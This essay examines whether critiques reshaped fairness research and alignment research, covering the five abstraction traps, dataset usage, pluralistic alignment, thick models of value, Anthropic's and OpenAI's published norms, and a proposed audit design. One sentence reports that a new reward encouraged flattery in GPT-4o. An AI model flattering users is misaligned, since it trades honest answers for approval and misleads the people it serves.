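Fairness researchers try to build systems that do not discriminate. One of their standard examples is a risk score for courts, which predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing if a judge releases them before trial. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fairness belongs to a whole institution, such as a court, and that researchers make a mistake when they treat it as a property of the software. They named Agre and Suchman among their predecessors and described five traps:

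- Framing: the model leaves out part of the system that makes the decision. A risk tool gives a recommendation, but judges do not always follow it.
- Portability: a tool designed for one setting misleads people in another. Programmers prize reusable code, yet even two court districts can have different concerns about fairness.
- Formalism: a mathematical definition misses part of what fairness means. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical.
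- Ripple effect: the tool changes the institution that uses it. Punishment has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for dangerousness may lead judges to concentrate on keeping dangerous people locked up.
- Solutionism: the designers never ask whether to build the tool at all. If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, a better prediction may not be what the court needs.

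A numerical example shows how the framing trap works. The demographic parity difference, a common measure of fairness, is the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which a system selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so the difference is zero. The judge then releases 10 of those 20 people in one group but 2 in the other, and otherwise follows the tool. The court detains 10 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second, a difference of eight percentage points. The guarantee of zero difference was correct for the tool's recommendations but did not cover the judge's decisions.

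More mathematics won't resolve the formalism trap, because definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another will miss their court hearings. A tool that predicts perfectly who will miss them makes no errors, so it satisfies any rule that requires equal error rates. But it flags the two groups at different rates, so it fails demographic parity, which requires those rates to be equal. Somebody has to decide which definition suits the court.

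Selbst and colleagues suggested drawing a model's boundary to include at least one technical element and one social one, such as a tool and the judge who uses it. They did not ask researchers to give up modelling.

### What fairness researchers did next

Later work clearly credits the critique. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for a software package that measures unfairness, attributes the five traps to Selbst and colleagues and explains each with an example. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, 2020) proposes including a system's social setting in the model by having people with different views build a shared theory of what causes what. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field was actively engaging with critics from the social study of technology.

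The critique also reached official guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) added human and institutional sources of bias to the statistical kind. They warned against "techno-solutionism" and said that developers should consider whether technology is a solution to the problem at all. FedScoop reported that this was the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as socio-technical. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology, commenting on the draft, noted that it already cited the 2019 paper. But the guidance is voluntary, and it draws on so many sources that nobody can say how much of it is due to Selbst and colleagues. It also contains evidence against a wider change, since Schwartz and colleagues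 wrote, three years after the critique, that attempts to deal with AI bias were still focused on datasets and algorithms.

Fairlearn shows that people can teach a critique without changing their tools much. The package still measures fairness by comparing results between groups. Its developers say it best suits two kinds of harm, unequal allocation and unequal quality of service, because these are the easiest to measure.

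Dataset choices are a harder test than citations of whether research directions have changed, because researchers have to choose a dataset whatever they cite in the introduction. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) recorded 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers up to 2021, then checked papers from two conferences in 2023. The Adult dataset is a table of 1994 American census data that researchers use to predict people's incomes, and the COMPAS dataset contains criminal defendants' records.

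| Dataset | Share of uses up to 2021 | Share of uses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30.0% | 20.3% |
| COMPAS | 24.6% | 12.5% |
| German Credit | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Folktables | – | 15.6% |

The 2023 figures cover only about 64 uses, so the fall in Adult's share could be chance, though this is less likely for the fall in COMPAS's share. The appearance of Folktables is a real change, but the five traps don't explain it. The dataset comes from *Retiring Adult* (2021), whose introduction gives mainly statistical reasons for it. Adult was old, more than 300 fairness papers had used it, and results depended on its rather extreme threshold for a high income. Folktables is also a ready-made table of American survey data, so a researcher can switch to it without learning anything about a court or an employer.

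Other habits barely changed. None of the experiments up to 2021 examined discrimination by religion or disability, and in 2023 only isolated experiments examined disability and still none examined religion. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were the most common datasets in the literature it reviewed, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests its method on Adult and COMPAS, which it calls "canonical" benchmarks.

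The best sign of a change in direction is the growing share of fairness papers that focus on a particular domain, such as health or employment. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) classified 1,570 papers by their titles and abstracts and found that this share rose from 12 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2023. They did not count papers that merely tested a general method on COMPAS as domain-specific, so the rise is a fair measure of how far research has escaped the portability trap.

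But it does badly on the third test. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the COMPAS risk scores, and in 2018 the public learned that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men. Lenders and Oloo found that papers on criminal justice and employment increased after these reports. Both reports came before the 2019 critique, which discusses the COMPAS dispute, so journalism may have prompted the critique as well as the research.

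People in the field also doubted that much had changed. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) surveyed the community of the main fairness conference, where Selbst and colleagues had presented their paper. Several respondents complained that the conference's papers were still solutionist, and one said they tended to make small improvements to technologies without asking where those technologies were appropriate. The critique changed what the field teaches and what one standards agency recommends, but it has had much less visible effect on experiments. None of these studies measured budgets.

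### Three kinds of pluralism

Alignment researchers have had less time to respond to their critics, but some have addressed the common complaint that a single reward function hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre and 40 per cent do not, ordinary preference training could teach a model to favour the ban every time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent many views.

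- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, perhaps by setting out the case for the ban and the case against it in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on passing drivers.
- A distributional model matches a population. Asked many times, it would favour the ban in about 60 per cent of its answers.

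Each definition depends on a choice that the mathematics does not determine. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt, or whose opinions it should match.

The proposal has changed the objectives of some later research, which credits it by name. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as the first formal account of Overton pluralism, and trains a single small model to give several perspectives. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adapts steerable pluralism to organisations, each with its own policy for making decisions.

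Its effect on data is less clear. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists datasets for this work, including one of 1,500 simulated users with invented personalities. But OpinionsQA, a widely used benchmark for matching a population's survey answers, came out in 2023, a year before the roadmap. Personalisation also counts as steerable pluralism, and companies would want to offer it even without philosophical criticism of reward functions.

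### Whether pluralism keeps the economic model

A sceptic could accept that alignment has become more pluralistic but say it still uses the economist's idea of a value. Smart and colleagues, who conducted the 2026 audit, call the shift "the pluralist turn". They also distinguish thin conceptions of value, which are bare abstractions, from thick ones, which include the purposes and social setting that make an activity understandable. A model could represent a million people's preferences and still contain only a thin account of each one.

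Some of the new methods fit this charge. *MixDPO* (2026) treats pluralism partly as variation in how strongly people express their preferences, and supports this with research on the economics of choice. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* aims for several perspectives but still trains with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, criticizes purely technical alignment and argues that alignment is a problem of governance, but he too starts from economics. His framework is the principal–agent model, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another.

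The charge fits the definitions less well. A distributional model has to match the share of people who give each answer, which does not require assuming that those people have utility functions. Deciding which answers belong in the Overton window requires a judgement about what is reasonable, which is not a preference in the economist's sense.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) takes an intermediate position by keeping preferences as the building blocks but dropping the single scale. It represents each of a person's priorities with its own preference model. The usual alternative is to combine the priorities in a weighted sum, which automatically settles conflicts that the person may not have settled.

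*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the building blocks with "thick models of value", which include some account of what a value is and how it connects to reasons, other values and social practices. Edelman and colleagues share the objection that a record of preferences leaves out people's reasons. *Whose Alignment?* offers some experimental support for this objection. In one domain, models whose answers were about equally accurate differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding.

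The most developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply. They might say they would look for a kind or supportive reply, and people who disagree about abortion could share that value. A survey of preferences would instead ask which advice the chatbot should give, and a request for principles might attract slogans such as "pro-choice" or "pro-life".

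Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. This comparison slightly understates how restrictive the approach can be. Under one of the theories they discuss, "acquiring wealth" would not count as a value because it is only a means to something else. A person who regards a fortune as the achievement of a lifetime could reasonably say that the theory excludes something they value.

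Thick models are good evidence that critique can change what individuals work on. Ryan Lowe, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, and Zhi-Xuan are both core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*. But Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so the models are weak evidence that the field has changed.

### Written norms for Claude and ChatGPT

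Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the dominant practice of alignment had not yet taken account of the debates about preferences. They wanted developers to align each system with the standards of its social role. In 2026 two leading developers published norms that look, at first sight, like a response to this proposal.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude, explaining the character and conduct it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules, and the constitution suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical and effective professional would do in its position. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's changes to its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI arranged the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency,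 and care. It also dropped much of its detailed advice on style.

| Question | Role-based proposal | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the model aim at? | The standards of a good assistant | Safety, good character and real helpfulness | Faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits |
| What is a request evidence of? | A wish, which considered values can outweigh | A need, to interpret in light of deeper goals and well-being | What the person values, of which it is ordinarily the clearest sign |
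| Who sets the norms? | Everyone affected, through negotiation | Anthropic, with outside comments | OpenAI |
| Why take this approach? | Preferences leave out reasons and social norms | Rules without reasons may generalise badly | Capable models need judgement where instructions run out |

Anthropic's document is closer to the role-based proposal, since the imagined professional is much like the ideal of a good assistant. OpenAI's foundation is nearer to the preferentist view that a system should serve its user's wishes, although it also refers to what people value and adds limits. Both differ most from the proposal in who decides, because neither company gives the final say to the people its models affect.

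Not every critic of preferences would object to that. *Position* warns that if some parties to a negotiation hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse them. Public consultation also has practical difficulties. Edelman and colleagues mention an exercise that collected principles for a constitution from the public, one of which was that the AI "should be fun". They think nobody could apply such a principle consistently.

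The companies' published reasons are poor evidence that the critics influenced them. The companies cite how training generalises and what capable models need, not incomplete preferences or negotiated roles. The dates don't suggest influence either, because Anthropic was already training models on written principles in 2022, two years before *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. New capabilities explain the change more simply, because a long document about character is useless for training a model that cannot understand it, and by 2026 models could. The critics may still have influenced people who drafted these documents.

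Edelman and colleagues had already criticised this way of stating values. They classed Anthropic's earlier constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec as "values-as-text", strings of words with no structure connecting one principle to another. For example, if a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. The 2026 documents partly answer this criticism by giving reasons and priorities. They can't answer the objection in *The Specification Trap* (2025) that someone who applies several principles to one case still has to decide which comes first, a decision the principles don't contain.

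Training has changed less than the documents. When Anthropic introduced its constitution, it said that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution therefore affects the model partly through comparisons, as the instructions given to contractors did for InstructGPT, but a model now does the rating. *Whose Alignment?* still describes the dominant approach as often relying on aggregated human preferences.

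OpenAI's published principles already included honesty, so an auditor who read only those principles would have missed the new reward that encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

### The argument from commercial incentives

Jessica Dai criticizes the whole field in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She argues that none of these ideas has any influence, because companies adopt whatever helps them sell a product. She observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have customers, competitors and investors, and that their main alignment methods are almost exactly what a company would want for improving a chatbot. She compares training on human feedback to a focus group.

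She thinks the incentives also affect which values the companies choose. It is easier to say what makes a product generally useful than what would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to roughly average people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements. The resulting chatbot may only sound good. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei, so the training that removed slurs may not have removed the stereotype.

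Dai believes that most people at these companies are sincere, does not want them to stop, and accepts that their methods may reduce some harms. But she claims that the fit between alignment research and product development is "a bit too coincidental".

Christiano and colleagues published their work on learning from preferences in 2017, years before anyone sold a chatbot trained this way, so the method did not begin as product development. A method can also make a product both safer and easier to sell, as brakes do for a car. Some alignment research, such as the work governments funded after the debate safety case, has no obvious product.

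But Dai could accept all this and say that incentives decide which ideas spread, wherever they come from. That version is more plausible. If it is right, we would expect companies to adopt steerable pluralism quickly, because customers will pay for a model that adapts to them, and to be slow to let outsiders negotiate the model's norms, because that would reduce their control. The evidence so far fits, but it also fits the simpler explanation that negotiating with everyone affected is much harder than adjusting a model to one customer. The commercial explanation would gain support if companies also neglected methods that were cheap and effective but reduced sales.

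### A before-and-after audit

Most of the counts in fairness research compare a field with its own past, so they can't show what would have happened without the critique. An audit could estimate this better by also following a second field that faced similar pressures but had little contact with the critics. The critique of preferentism would suit such an audit because it appeared in 2024, the year Smart and colleagues' sample ends, and many of their questions could be asked again.

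1. Before reading any papers, the auditors write down a change that the critique recommends and commercial pressure would not obviously produce. One candidate is that researchers record which standard each rater applied and why the rater chose an answer. Personalisation would be a bad choice because companies want it anyway.
2. They choose a comparison field. Researchers who train image generators also fit rewards to people's choices and also work for companies with products to sell. The auditors would have to check that these researchers had rarely cited the critique.
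3. They draw papers at random from the same conferences for every year from several years before the critique to several years after. A change that began too early cannot be its effect.
4. Two coders read each paper with the date, authors and references removed. The auditors drop any question on which the coders cannot agree in a trial, as happened with whether a paper treats values as static.
5. Interviewers ask researchers why they changed their methods before mentioning the critique, then compare the answers with dated drafts, code and grant applications. The applications would also supply the missing evidence about budgets.

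The estimated effect is

(critiqued field after − critiqued field before) − (comparison field after − comparison field before)

Suppose the new practice rises from 10 to 30 per cent of papers in the critiqued field and from 12 to 24 per cent in the comparison field, where few people had read the critics. Subtracting the comparison field's 12-point rise from the critiqued field's 20-point rise leaves 8 percentage points that could be attributed to the critique.

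An audit like this would need about 540 papers from each field in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent while the comparison field stays at 20. Smart and colleagues read 94 in all. Coding errors make a rise harder to detect. If coders misclassify 15 per cent of papers in each direction, a true rise of 10 points will look like 7.

Even a large audit could give a misleading estimate. Researchers in the comparison group may adopt ideas from the critique without citing it, which would make the estimate too low. The critique and the new practice may also share a cause that affects only one of the fields. For example, language models that could follow long instructions made written norms practical for developers and more interesting to critics at about the same time. The interviews and dated drafts can help detect this by showing whether a team changed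 its method before or after it encountered the argument.

Thick models of value could be the next case. Few implementations exist, so auditors could record what developers do now and publish their predictions before the idea spreads.
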